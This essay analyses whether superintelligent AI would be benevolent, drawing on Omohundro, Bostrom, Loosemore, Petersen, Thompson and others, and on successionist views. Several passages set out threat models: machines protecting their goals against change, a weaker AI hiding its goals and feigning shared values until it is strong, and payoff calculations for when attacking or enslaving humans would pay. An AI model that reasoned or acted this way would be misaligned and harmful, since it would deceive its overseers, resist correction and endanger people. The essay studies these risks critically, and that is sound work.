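The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals. By "drives" he meant tendencies that appear in a system of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

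Omohundro's argument begins with self-improvement. A chess machine that improves its own algorithms will play better in every later game, so it has a strong reason to rewrite itself. But if it accidentally changes its goal, its later behavior will be bad by its present standards. It therefore has reason to make its goals explicit before changing anything, and then to protect them. In the transcript *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) imagines an agent that loves books until a malicious arsonist persuades it to burn them. The changed agent would do more harm to its old goal than one that had stopped working.

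Omohundro also expected self-improving machines to make their preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, wasting time and fuel. A machine that found such a loop in its preferences would have a reason to remove it. According to a theorem in economics, an agent without such flaws behaves as if it were maximizing a single utility function, which it could then protect.

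This part of the argument is less secure. Bostrom points out that an agent with inconsistent beliefs can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but that an agent who never bets runs little risk and may save effort by leaving the beliefs alone. The same could be true of inconsistent preferences. A machine that did make its preferences consistent would have to decide which ones to give up. Until then, it would have no single goal to protect, and its goals might change as it clarified them.

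### When changing a goal would pay

Even a machine with a perfectly clear goal would sometimes have a reason to change it. Suppose, in the example, that people can inspect the machine's goal and will probably destroy the machine unless it becomes kind. Let *p* be the chance that it survives with its present goal. Keeping that goal then yields an expected *p* × 1 trillion paperclips, and adopting kindness yields 1 billion, so if *p* is less than one in a thousand, the machine should become kind for the sake of paperclips. Pretending to be kind would serve its present goal even better, so it has this reason to change only if people can detect the pretence.

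Bostrom lists several exceptions of this sort. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. It might change its goals because others want it to, or to frustrate their wishes. If part of its utility function took up a lot of memory and would almost never affect a decision, the agent might delete that part. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion.

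In a footnote, Bostrom adds another case, in which an agent believes that similar agents exist elsewhere in the universe and that its own choices are evidence of theirs. It might adopt a goal of helping them, since this would be evidence that they were doing the same for it. Bostrom notes that it could get the same result by acting as if it had that goal. Either way, it would be helping agents that reason as it does, and these might not include people.

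Omohundro gives three exceptions, one of which is also about storage. Another involves a deliberately odd goal, which is to maximize how long the machine's stored utility function equals zero. The machine could achieve this only by overwriting the goal. The third, which he credits to Carl Shulman, involves a threat. A machine might make itself want revenge on anyone who harmed it, however much it lost by taking it, and then show others that it had done so, to deter them.

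Of the reasons a machine might have for changing its goals, only the desire to become compassionate leads to kindness by its nature, and someone would have to give the machine that desire. With the other reasons, the new goal depends on the circumstances. For example, a machine that changed its goals to please powerful people would become cruel if those people wanted cruelty.

A more recent objection is that rational agents have no general reason to preserve their goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* that abandoning a goal is not itself a failure to take the means to one's goals. Once a machine has given up the goal of making paperclips, making few of them is no longer a failure by its own standards, so it has not been irrational at any point.

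This may be right about what counts as irrational. But a machine that always chooses the future with the most paperclips will reject the change, whether or not accepting it would be irrational. Southan, Ward and Semler allow that an agent who believes something is wrong might have a reason not to become someone who would do it. That could make moral convictions harder to give up than a liking for paperclips, but it would also protect a fanatic's convictions.

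### Knowing what the programmers meant

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore (2014) argues that many stories about dangerous machines contradict themselves. In his main example, programmers tell a superintelligence to maximize human pleasure, and it decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. The programmers object that they didn't mean this, but the machine continues anyway.

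Loosemore argues that a machine this intelligent would know it could be wrong, because it would know that its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and its searches have to be cut short. Yet it is assumed to treat its conclusion as beyond question even when its programmers point out an obvious mistake. Loosemore calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility" and says no coherent mind could hold it while knowing its own limits. He expects that a machine with this flaw would notice the contradiction and redesign itself to take more context into account, which would make it safe.

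His argument works for a machine whose goal is to give people what they meant by pleasure. For that machine, the protest is excellent evidence of a mistake, and ignoring it would be bad reasoning. Programmers would have good reason to build such a machine.

But suppose the programmers have instead written a goal that amounts to raising the level of dopamine in human brains. This machine can doubt all its conclusions, recheck whether the dopamine drip works, and even ask the programmers for technical advice. If they protest, that shows what they wanted, but it is not evidence about dopamine levels. The machine may have known for years what they wanted, and it does not care. A tax lawyer who exploits a loophole may also know exactly what the legislators intended, and nobody thinks the lawyer is less intelligent for it.

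Loosemore insists his objection is about logic and does not assume that machines share human values. But the second machine's beliefs are consistent with one another, and its actions are consistent with its goal. The conflict is between its goal and what the programmers wanted, and they created that conflict when they wrote the goal.

Loosemore has a better point about safeguards. Yudkowsky had suggested adding code that would check the machine's goal against the programmers' intentions, but worried that a machine told to maximize their satisfaction might rewire their brains to make them satisfied. Loosemore asks why a machine that was supposed to consult its programmers would rewire them before asking. A machine whose rule is to ask first and accept the answer wouldn't, but one whose rule is to maximize their satisfaction might, so the programmers still have to choose the right rule and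 write it correctly.

Loosemore's confidence that the redesigned machine would be safe is also hard to justify. He wants it to weigh many weak considerations at once, as people do, and he counts the world's roughly seven billion humans as working examples of this design. But many people have understood what others wanted and hurt them anyway.

### Working out an unclear goal

Petersen thinks the danger comes mostly from imagining that a machine's goal would be clear from the start. If programmers cannot fully specify even what counts as a paperclip, the machine will have to learn the rest. But it is hard to see how anything could learn a final goal. To correct the goal, the machine needs a standard, which then seems to be its real final goal. Without a standard, any change is arbitrary. Petersen calls this "Hume's dilemma".

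Petersen's solution is coherence, fitting beliefs and goals together so that they support one another while keeping all of them open to revision. For example, a goal that both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometres long would be incoherent, so the machine would have to revise it. He considers coherence substantial enough to guide reasoning but too formal to count as a goal itself.

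He then argues that coherence leads to ethics:

1. A coherent agent cooperates with its future selves. The philosopher Sharon Street imagines a woman, Hortense, who is as indifferent to future Tuesdays as Parfit's man. She books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic, but knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she plans to have thugs drag her there. She seems less like one agent than two at war.
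2. Software can split and copy itself, so there is no sharp line between a machine's future self and a descendant that carries on its goal.
3. The machine's designers passed a goal on to it, just as it passes its goal on to its descendants. To learn what its own goal is, it should therefore consider what they wanted. They presumably wanted paperclips that people could use, which requires people.
4. There is no sharp line between the designers' goals and everyone else's, so the machine should try to make all of them cohere. Even if its designer was a mad scientist who wanted to turn everyone into paperclips, it would consider other people's goals as well.
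5. Reconciling everyone's goals in order to decide on one's own is, or is close to, ethical reasoning.

The third step is the weakest. A paperclip maximizer cares what its descendants want because they will determine how many paperclips exist. Its designers have already built it, so it has no similar reason to serve their wishes. If it aims to find out what they meant by "paperclip", their wishes are important evidence, but then the designers have already given it the kind of goal that Loosemore's argument depends on.

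The lack of a sharp line between a machine's goals and other people's does not give it much reason to drop a bad goal either. Noon is different from midnight even though day shades into night. A machine could likewise accept that its goals shade into other people's and still give most weight to the ones nearest its own. It could also become coherent by ignoring other people's goals completely, as Gibbard's Caligula does.

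The machine's method of learning matters too. Petersen borrows a design from Bostrom in which the machine considers many possible utility functions and weights each by how likely it is to be the right one. The machine needs a criterion for what makes a function right, and Petersen admits that nobody knows how to specify this. The machine might become kind if the criterion were based on what people would want, but it might not if the criterion were based on the programmers' literal words.

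Petersen concedes that if someone could describe a paperclip exactly, by its alloy, shape and size, and a machine with only that goal could become superintelligent, then "we would still be in serious trouble". He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent, and still recommends treading "very carefully". Someone who summarized his case as six independent claims and gave each an 82 percent chance would also get about 30 percent for all six being true.

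### Competition between machines

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (lumpenspace, 2026), posted on LessWrong in April, argues that a machine might keep its goal faithfully and still lose to rivals with better goals. The essay grants that a paperclip maximizer is possible and that a machine could understand human morality without adopting it. It disputes the assumption that a machine would keep such a narrow goal after people had trained it and it had then rewritten itself and competed with others.

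One reason a superintelligence might give up a goal such as making paperclips is that the goal would be hard to keep. "Paperclip" is a concept from everyday human life, so each time the machine's understanding of physics changed, it would have to work out again which arrangements of matter counted. It would also have to resist redesigns that improved its motivation but weakened its interest in paperclips. A rival that wanted only to become more capable would have neither problem. Lumpenspace, who draws on the philosopher Nick Land, therefore expects the machines that win out to value intelligence for its own sake. Humanity is meant to be an example, because an evolved urge to explore the next valley has led people to map the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

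How much this matters depends on how long the competition lasts. Suppose the burden makes a paperclip maximizer grow 1 percent less than its rival in each generation. If they start out equal, after ten generations it will be about 90 percent of its rival's size, and after five hundred it will be less than 1 percent. A small disadvantage would be decisive in a long contest, but it would hardly matter if one machine defeated all the others early on.

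Lumpenspace regards such an early victory as the best objection, and replies that the winner would still have to maintain itself, control its descendants and prepare for unknown threats. In the discussion that followed, lumpenspace compared the winner to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds and still declined. But those empires were made up of people who wanted different things. A machine might be able to fill its territory with copies that all wanted paperclips and checked one another for errors.

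Other readers doubted that new knowledge would change a goal so much. One said that physics students do not usually change their taste in art after a course on quantum mechanics. Another answered that losing a belief in God can change a person's values a great deal. Lumpenspace objected that a physics course does not make anyone vastly more intelligent. That is true, but neither does losing a belief in God, so neither example is much evidence about a superintelligence.

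Competition might not favour intelligence. A reader pointed out that ants are very successful, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs could beat a few brilliant ones. Thinking uses energy, so selection favours it only where its benefits outweigh the energy it uses. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that if they were, people could change the environment faster than ants could adapt.

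Several readers said that none of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, even in Arbital's strong form, because a mind can exist without winning a competition. They were right about the thesis, but lumpenspace's question matters more for predicting what will happen.

Even if lumpenspace's argument were correct, it would not support the inference from intelligence to benevolence. Lumpenspace wrote in the essay that "no love for humans follows", and in the comments denied claiming that peaceful coexistence was likely. A superintelligence that cared only about becoming more intelligent could want the Earth as raw material for computers.

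### Changing for the better

The critics have made a good case that a superintelligence's goals could change, especially if those goals started out vague or inconsistent. They have not shown that the goals would become good, except in machines already built to care about what people want.

People do sometimes become better by thinking about their lives, which may be why it is appealing to think a machine could too. Petersen mentions Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, who learns to value warmth and good cheer over money. But Scrooge had loved his sister and had once been engaged to be married, and the story works by reminding him of this. He already had values that conflicted with his greed, whereas a pure paperclip maximizer has no second value that anyone could appeal to.

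Bostrom gives the less dramatic example of people who decide to have a child. They often expect to love the child for its own sake, even if they do not particularly like children at the time. They choose to acquire a new final goal, but usually because they already want something that comes with it, such as the experience of being a parent.

A real superintelligence might have many conflicting goals, more like Scrooge than the paperclip maximizer. Reflection could then change it a great deal, and a little kindness among its original goals might grow or disappear. A machine that mostly wanted paperclips and cared slightly about people could notice that these goals conflicted and resolve the conflict by ceasing to care about people.

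## Whether treating people well would serve a superintelligence's own goals

A machine that didn't care about people might still treat them well if it gained by doing so. The online essay *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* calls this possibility "cooperative instrumental convergence". Many difficult tasks require cooperation, so machines with very different final goals might all find it useful to cooperate with people and with one another.

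The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals, so it does not count against the hope that a superintelligence would treat people well as a means to its own ends. A machine whose only final goal was to make paperclips could trade honestly with people for a thousand years if that helped it make more. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) therefore goes too far in claiming that the thesis directly demonstrates that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. Someone who expects kindness to serve the machine's goals can accept the thesis completely, so a critic has to answer them by looking at how powerful the machine would be and what people could offer it.

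### Fox and Shulman's reply

Two years before Bostrom published the orthogonality thesis, Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways in which greater intelligence might improve an agent's conduct, in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010). The agent might help people because it expected to benefit, it might acquire a lasting disposition to be benevolent, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that in a highly intelligent machine each was insufficient or unlikely, unless the machine's makers deliberately designed for it.

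A machine that helps people for its own benefit has reason to do so only while they can see what it does and reward or punish it. Fox made this point in a talk that the transhumanist Lincoln Cannon summarized in a reply, *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010).

A lasting disposition to treat people well would be more reassuring. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests, as Bostrom does, that a machine might rewrite its own goals to become better at cooperating and bargaining. If it made kindness a final goal while it was weak, its interest in preserving its final goals (goal-content integrity) would give it a reason to stay kind once it was strong. But a far-sighted machine would foresee this and, unless people could tell lasting kindness from temporary kindness, would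 be kind only for as long as it needed partners. A machine that became powerful before it needed anyone's trust would have no reason to change its goals.

Human beings sometimes begin by helping others for their own advantage and end by caring about them. LessWrong's entry on benevolence, which Fox edited, attributes the idea of this change to Kant and describes it as unlikely in a powerful machine, again because of goal-content integrity. People rarely plan the change. A nurse who took the job for the pay, for example, may grow fond of the patients. A machine with full control over its own goals could notice the same change beginning and prevent it.

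### When the threat of punishment is enough

Game theorists use the repeated prisoner's dilemma to work out when self-interest alone will sustain cooperation. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or betray. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both betray, each gets 1. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more points by betraying, whatever the other player does.

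Repetition changes this if each player threatens never to cooperate again after a betrayal. A traitor then gains 2 in the present round, by getting 5 instead of 3, but loses 2 in every later round, by getting 1 instead of 3. Let *w* be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with this one, so that a *w* of 0.9 means a payoff next round counts for 90 percent as much as the same payoff now. Cooperating forever is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Betraying is worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

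*w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Two selfish players who care moderately about the future can therefore cooperate indefinitely. Neither has to like the other or know anything about ethics.

The calculation assumes that the victim survives to carry out the threat. A superintelligence might be able to remove people and take over their mines, factories and land. Its income after the betrayal would then depend on how well it could use these things by itself, and that income would affect how much it would have to value the future to cooperate.

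| Machine's payoff per round after betraying people | Weight on the future needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 |

In this game, the weight the machine gives to future rounds must be less than 1, the value at which it would care about every future round as much as the present one. If it can get 3 or more per round without people, no such weight will make it cooperate. At 4 per round, it gains from betrayal immediately and in every later round.

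The 4 is only an assumption, and some philosophers doubt that anyone has shown it to be realistic. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support the argument that machines would seek power and disempower humanity in the process. If that is right, people have less reason to expect an attack, but they still lack a reason to expect kindness, since a machine with nothing to gain by removing people might also have nothing to gain by looking after them.

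### A machine that might lose

A machine would also have to consider the chance that its attack would fail. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argues that AI systems that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity are less dangerous than one might expect, because they are less likely to win a conflict and so have less reason to start one. The choice depends on how the expected value of cooperating compares with the values of successful and failed aggression.

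Suppose a machine values each round 0.9 times as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is worth 30 to it. A successful attack, which yields 5 in the first round and 4 in each later round, is worth 41 after discounting. If people would destroy the machine after a failed attack, leaving it with nothing, it should attack only if its chance of winning is greater than 30/41, or about 73 percent.

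Shulman suggests that people could make conflict less attractive by building machines whose demands take few resources to satisfy, and by credibly committing to narrow the gap between what a machine gets by cooperating and what it could get by force. In the example, raising the machine's payoff from cooperation to 3.9 per round would make an attack worthwhile only if the machine's chance of winning was above 95 percent. This advice is useful for machines of roughly human strength, but the remaining gap would still give a superintelligence that was almost certain to win a reason to attack.

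A machine that expects to become stronger could also cooperate now and attack later. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI weaker than humans would be rational to hide its goals and pretend to share theirs. It also points out that deals between humans tend to work when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict, and that no such balance may exist with sufficiently intelligent, autonomous AI. On this view, several years of good behaviour by a weaker machine would be poor evidence of what it would do later.

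### Trading with a much stronger partner

The economist Henry Thompson (not the Thompson who discussed gifted children) gives the most detailed recent case that self-interest would restrain a superintelligence. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Thompson imagines a paperclip maximizer that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that people own. If people can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than they would from the theft, the machine will buy the zinc.

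Thompson then makes the machine too strong to punish. If people can move some of their production to the territory of a rival machine that takes less, the first machine has a reason to limit what it steals. If they have nowhere to go, it may still tax them instead of taking everything, because people who lose everything have little reason to keep producing. Let *S* be what the machine gets by taking everything once, *T* what it gets each round by taxing, and *s* what it gets in each round after it has taken everything. Taxing is the better policy when

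*w* ≥ (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*)

With values of 5, 3 and 1, the threshold is 0.5, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would easily pass it, because software with backup copies can expect a long future. He also warns that powerful machines could be more rapacious if they were built to care only about the near future, which some researchers hope would make machines safer.

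But Thompson assumes that robbing people lowers the machine's later income, which is reasonable as long as people are the best miners available. If the machine could run the mines better with its own robots, *s* might be 4, and the threshold would again be 2. Patience would then make the machine more dangerous. Removing people would be worth 11 more than cooperating with them at a weight of 0.9, and 101 more at 0.99, because the machine would care about many more rounds of higher income.

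Thompson, like Hall, relies on comparative advantage, and expects a superintelligence to leave zinc mining to people while it designs nanomachines or plans interstellar travel. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, reply that this assumes the machine lacks the will or the opportunity to eliminate people and trade with a better partner.

Their example is the British workhorse. Britain had 3.25 million working horses in 1901, but after the internal combustion engine arrived, the number fell to under two million by 1924. Comparative advantage guaranteed that employing horses was always worthwhile at some wage. But that wage was "so low that it did not pay for their feed", as the economic historian Gregory Clark explains in a passage that Sotala and Yampolskiy quote.

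Fox had also used the example of horses in his talk to show the limits of kindness motivated by gain, and Cannon objected that the growing animal rights movement gives more reason for hope. The movement shows that a powerful species can become kinder to weaker ones. But its members mostly care about animals for their own sake, so it is poor evidence that being kind to horses benefits people.

Thompson's last case is a machine that has only one chance to steal and so gains nothing by keeping people productive. People could respond by making only what they need to survive, which would leave the machine very little to steal. If it wanted more of a good, such as zinc, it would have to pay in advance. Thompson adapts this argument from a model of bandits and producers in late precolonial west central Africa. The argument works when the strong party wants something that the weak haven't made yet.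 A machine that wanted the land under people's houses could take it immediately, however little they produced.

Even where Thompson's argument succeeds, people might not fare well. In his model, a machine that is too strong to punish and has a long-term interest in human output never trades fairly, because it gains more by taxing people. It might also enslave them. Thompson expects a patient slave-owner to provide food, healthcare and education if these raised output, and to avoid torture if it lowered output. These incentives would protect a healthy miner better than someone too old or ill to work. He also suggests that people could bribe a self-sufficient machine to stop polluting, but a machine that needed nothing from people might be hard to bribe.

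Robin Hanson, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, would rely on law. If machines respected property rights, people could live well on a small fraction of the world's wealth while the machines owned the rest. Retired people already live in a similar way, and the young do not band together to rob them. Sotala and Yampolskiy answer that a much cleverer machine could respect property rights and still trick people out of almost everything they owned through a series of bad trades. The comparison also leaves out much of the reason old people are safe, which is that the young expect to be old one day and that many of the old people they know are their parents and grandparents.

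### Rivals, observers and survival

There might be more than one superintelligence. Machines of similar strength could punish one another's betrayals, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests that they might then keep their agreements. People would benefit only if the agreements covered them. At the Berlin Conference of 1884 and 1885, for example, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any Africans. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, Hall thought that a community of machines trading with one another could improve very quickly and leave humans behind.

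Rivalry could restrain a machine in another way. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, points out that a paperclip maximizer would have to learn to take resources from others, just as it would have to learn to make paperclips. It might delegate this task to another AI, but that AI could then turn its new power against its creator, so a cautious paperclip maximizer might decide not to build it. This protects people only as long as the machine can neither control such an AI nor seize resources without one.

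A machine that had defeated every visible rival still could not be sure that nothing stronger was watching. An older civilization might judge newcomers by how they treat the weak, and might destroy those that behave badly. In the earlier example, removing people is worth 41 and cooperating is worth 30. A machine certain to defeat people should therefore still spare them if it put the chance of being destroyed for attacking above about 27 percent. At lower probabilities it would still attack, unless the punishment was far worse than destruction or it had much less to gain from attacking. It would also have to consider observers who might instead punish it for wasting resources on people.

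Cannon agrees with Fox that people should engineer benevolence carefully and not assume that it will emerge. But he questions whether a superintelligence could last without it. He doubts that a mind could survive if it was too inflexible to respond to the evolutionary pressures that, in his view, have made humans kinder. *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* similarly describes complex adaptive systems as converging on cooperation, and betrayal as a pathological exception.

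These pressures, like those in Goertzel's argument about compassion, worked on beings who needed one another. They might make a society of machines peaceful without making it kind to outsiders. They might also act too slowly to help a cruel superintelligence's victims, who would die long before it collapsed if that took ten thousand years.

Cannon also asks how a ruthless machine could win wars, make money or cure cancer if it destroyed the world in which those things are possible. This is a good point about some goals. Money is worthless without anyone to accept it, so a machine trying to get rich would need trading partners of some kind. But paperclips can exist without people, and a machine whose goal was to reduce the number of people with cancer could achieve it by killing everyone.

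### Musk's curious machine

Elon Musk has proposed giving a machine a goal that would make people useful to it. In April 2023, he told the Fox News host Tucker Carlson that he planned to build "TruthGPT", an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the universe (Fortune, 2023). He thought this "might be the best path to safety" (Silicon Republic, *Elon Musk is working on a ‘truth-seeking’ rival to ChatGPT*, 2023). He said such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humans because "we are an interesting part of the universe".

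Musk wants the makers of a superintelligence to give it curiosity as its final goal, and he expects it to preserve people as a means of satisfying that goal. He does not claim that every intelligent machine would be good. The idea has some force because people take up very little of the universe, so even a slight interest in them might outweigh what the machine would give up by leaving them alone. A living species also reveals much more than an extinct one about how it thinks and behaves.

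But a curious machine would have a reason to keep people only as long as it could learn more by keeping them than by using their resources for something else. A machine that wanted to understand the whole universe might learn more by turning the matter in human cities into telescopes. It could preserve a few thousand people and still learn most of what it wanted to know about the species. It could also study recordings or simulations, much as Moravec imagined machines recreating people out of interest in the machines' own history.

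Musk compared the machine's attitude to the way humans try to protect chimpanzees, according to ForkLog's *Elon Musk unveils a truth-seeking alternative to ChatGPT*. Humans find chimpanzees fascinating, and some work hard to save them. Others have cleared their forests, and scientists have caged them and infected them with hepatitis to study the disease. Even zoos and reserves that treat chimpanzees well control where they live. An interest in humans could likewise lead a machine to keep some of them alive in captivity, and it would learn things by hurting them that it could not learn by leaving them alone.

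## Whether a morally good superintelligence would be good for people

If a superintelligence discovers the true morality and follows it perfectly, the first three steps of the main argument hold. Whether people fare well then depends on the fourth step, that what is right is good for them. Even people who expect a superintelligence to be good may doubt this step. Pearce, who tries to show from empathy that a superintelligence would be benevolent, thinks it might turn a person's matter and energy into "a blissful smart angel".

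### A thousand minds for one

Total hedonistic utilitarianism ranks outcomes by adding up all the pleasure in each and subtracting all the pain, whoever feels them. Suppose the matter and energy that sustain one person could instead sustain a thousand digital minds, each as happy as that person. The digital minds would together have a thousand times as much happiness each year, so a machine that followed this theory would replace the person with them. It would replace all eight billion humans for the same reason.

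The human's suffering makes little difference to the total. If dying caused enough pain to cancel out ten happy years, a thousand of the new minds, each as happy as a person, would make up for it in less than four days. Even if each were only a hundredth as happy as a person, together they would still produce ten times as much happiness as the human did.

The machine could put its digital minds on other planets and leave people alone. But using the Earth's resources for digital minds too would produce a thousand times as much happiness as leaving them to people, and a machine that maximizes total happiness has no reason to make an exception for the Earth. The example assumes that digital minds can feel pleasure, and nobody knows whether they can. If they can't, the machine might still replace people with animals bred to be happier and eat less.

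Other moral theories have equally alarming results. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) describes a machine powerful enough to impose one moral theory on the universe. If its only goal were to minimize human suffering, it would probably kill everyone painlessly. If its goal were to satisfy as many human desires as possible, it might rewire people's brains so that they wanted only to lie on the ground.

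A moral realist can answer that people's horror at these outcomes is evidence that the theories are false. Philosophers do test moral theories against such reactions, and if the reactions are reliable, the true morality is probably better for humans than these theories imply. But people are not neutral about their own survival, so their horror may be poor evidence, just as a slave-owner's horror at abolition was poor evidence that slavery was right.

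### Which version of the theory

Even if we knew that morality was about producing the best results, as consequentialist theories such as utilitarianism hold, we could not be sure how a morally good superintelligence would affect people. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, point out that these theories have many "free variables", or questions on which people's intuitions conflict. *Moral divergence*, LessWrong's summary of the paper, mentions how much each pleasure or pain is worth, whether people's preferences must actually be satisfied or people need only feel that they are, and whether to add up everyone's welfare or take the average.

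The last question could determine whether humanity survives. Suppose people are happier than the digital minds that could replace them:

| | Number of minds | Happiness of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep people | 8 billion | 5 | 40 billion | 5 |
| Replace them | 8 trillion | 1 | 8 trillion | 1 |

A machine that maximized total happiness would replace everyone with digital minds, and one that maximized average happiness would not. If each digital mind instead had a happiness of 6, both machines would.

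According to LessWrong, Shulman and colleagues argue that machines with different versions of consequentialism shouldn't be expected to behave alike, even though human consequentialists who disagree about these questions still do for the most part. They cite psychological research suggesting that people make moral decisions mostly by unconscious intuition and use theories to justify them afterwards. A machine that followed only the explicit theory would lack the intuitions that restrain the theory's human supporters. They therefore argue against programming a machine with a ready-made moral theory, and recommend using moral psychology to develop better theories.

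They were writing about theories that programmers might choose. A machine that knew the true morality would know the right answers to these questions, but people who don't know the answers can't tell in advance whether it would spare them.

### Existing people and their rights

A theory could protect people by giving extra weight to those who already exist. In the first example, an existing person's happiness would have to count more than a thousand times as much as a new mind's to outweigh the thousand new minds. A stricter theory gives no weight to creating happy minds. It forbids the replacement, because people would lose their lives and no existing being would gain. But under this theory, the machine's only reason to want another generation of humans would be that people now alive may want one.

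Rights seem to offer better protection. If people have a right not to be killed, a machine may not kill one person to make room for a thousand happier ones. Deontological theories include duties, such as this duty not to kill, that do not depend mainly on producing good results. D'Alessandro argues in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* that many standard versions of these theories are less safe than they look.

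Many deontologists think the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone. Having a child creates a person who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing the pain counts as harming the child, having children is wrong unless the good in a typical life vastly outweighs the bad. The good may not outweigh the bad by that much, even in lives that people are glad to have. The conclusion that having children is wrong is called anti-natalism.

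A machine that accepted this might simply refuse to help anyone have children. Deontologists usually hold that a person may not do wrong to stop others from doing wrong. But some allow a person to commit a smaller wrong to avoid committing a larger one later. D'Alessandro imagines a machine that expects people to use it to settle the galaxy, which would create at least 10²³ new beings. It might disable the roughly 10¹⁰ people now alive to avoid taking part in what it considers a far greater wrong. A more scrupulous machine might sterilize people painlessly, or persuade their leaders that humanity should die out.

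This danger depends on the premise that creating someone with a good life can wrong that person, which many people reject. Without that premise, a right not to be killed would prevent the replacement. But people need more than this right to live well. D'Alessandro mentions that a machine might acquire, by permissible means, much of what civilization depends on, and then refuse to sell it at prices people could afford. A theory that protects people from this must also give them some claim to the machine's help or to a share of the world's resources.

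### Bostrom's two proposals

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered building a machine with the goal of doing what is morally right, a proposal he called "moral rightness". Its makers would not need to know what was right, because the machine could work that out better than they could. They could also tell it to do something else, such as shut itself down, if there were no moral truths. He compared this with having the machine do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The advantage of moral rightness is that the machine would act rightly even if those wishes turned out to be odious.

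The morally right action might be terrible for people. Bostrom wrote that if hedonistic utilitarianism were true, a superintelligence that did what was morally right might convert the accessible universe into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way to produce pleasure, so everyone would probably die, losing the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given them.

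Under Bostrom's weaker alternative, "moral permissibility", the machine would choose the morally permissible action that humanity's better-informed wishes would favour. This helps if morality only rules out certain acts, such as murder, and leaves a wide choice among the rest. It helps much less if, as many utilitarians believe, the only permissible act is the one with the best results, because the machine would then have to make the hedonium under either proposal.

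Bostrom thought people might reasonably refuse this sacrifice. He suggested letting the machine use the whole accessible universe except the Milky Way, which it would leave for humans, other animals and their descendants. A hundred billion galaxies would remain for producing pleasure, so the loss would be a tiny fraction of the total. He was inclined to prefer this compromise and considered it consistent with "placing great weight on morality".

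Häggström (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, objected that only the Milky Way matters to the choice, since what happens in the other galaxies is the same either way. In the Milky Way, the compromise might mean 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. On a utilitarian view, choosing it would be by far the most immoral act anyone on Earth had ever committed. He compared Bostrom's reasoning to excusing a murder because seven billion other people are still alive. But he shared Bostrom's preference for the compromise and was not sure what he would do.

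If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, Häggström's objection is hard to answer. People could keep the Milky Way only by building a machine slightly less than perfectly good.

### Worthy successors

Some people would accept AI replacing humanity. Moravec was content for humanity to give way to machine heirs, and others now hold similar views, called AI successionism. In September 2025, the AI market researcher Dan Faggella held an invitation-only symposium in New York on creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports that employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended.

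TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes Faggella's definition of a worthy successor as something with more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and moral value than all of humanity. At a symposium, he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He argued that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe, but that humans may not be its best carriers. If AI could spread consciousness much further and experience bliss that humans cannot imagine, he saw no good reason to tie morality "eternally to 23 chromosomes".

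*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some successionists explicitly oppose tormenting or destroying people, though they remain open to a digital species replacing humanity. The replacement could be gradual, with people living out comfortable lives and having fewer children. Successionists also take seriously the idea, accepted by most moral theories, that a being's value does not depend on its species. An AI company researcher at the gathering was more relaxed about extinction, telling Vox that he was okay with it "on the cosmic level" because the human spirit would survive in machines trained on human writing.

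Observers disagree about how common these views are. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, thinks that few people hold them but that those who do have great influence. Vox calls successionism "not a fringe view".

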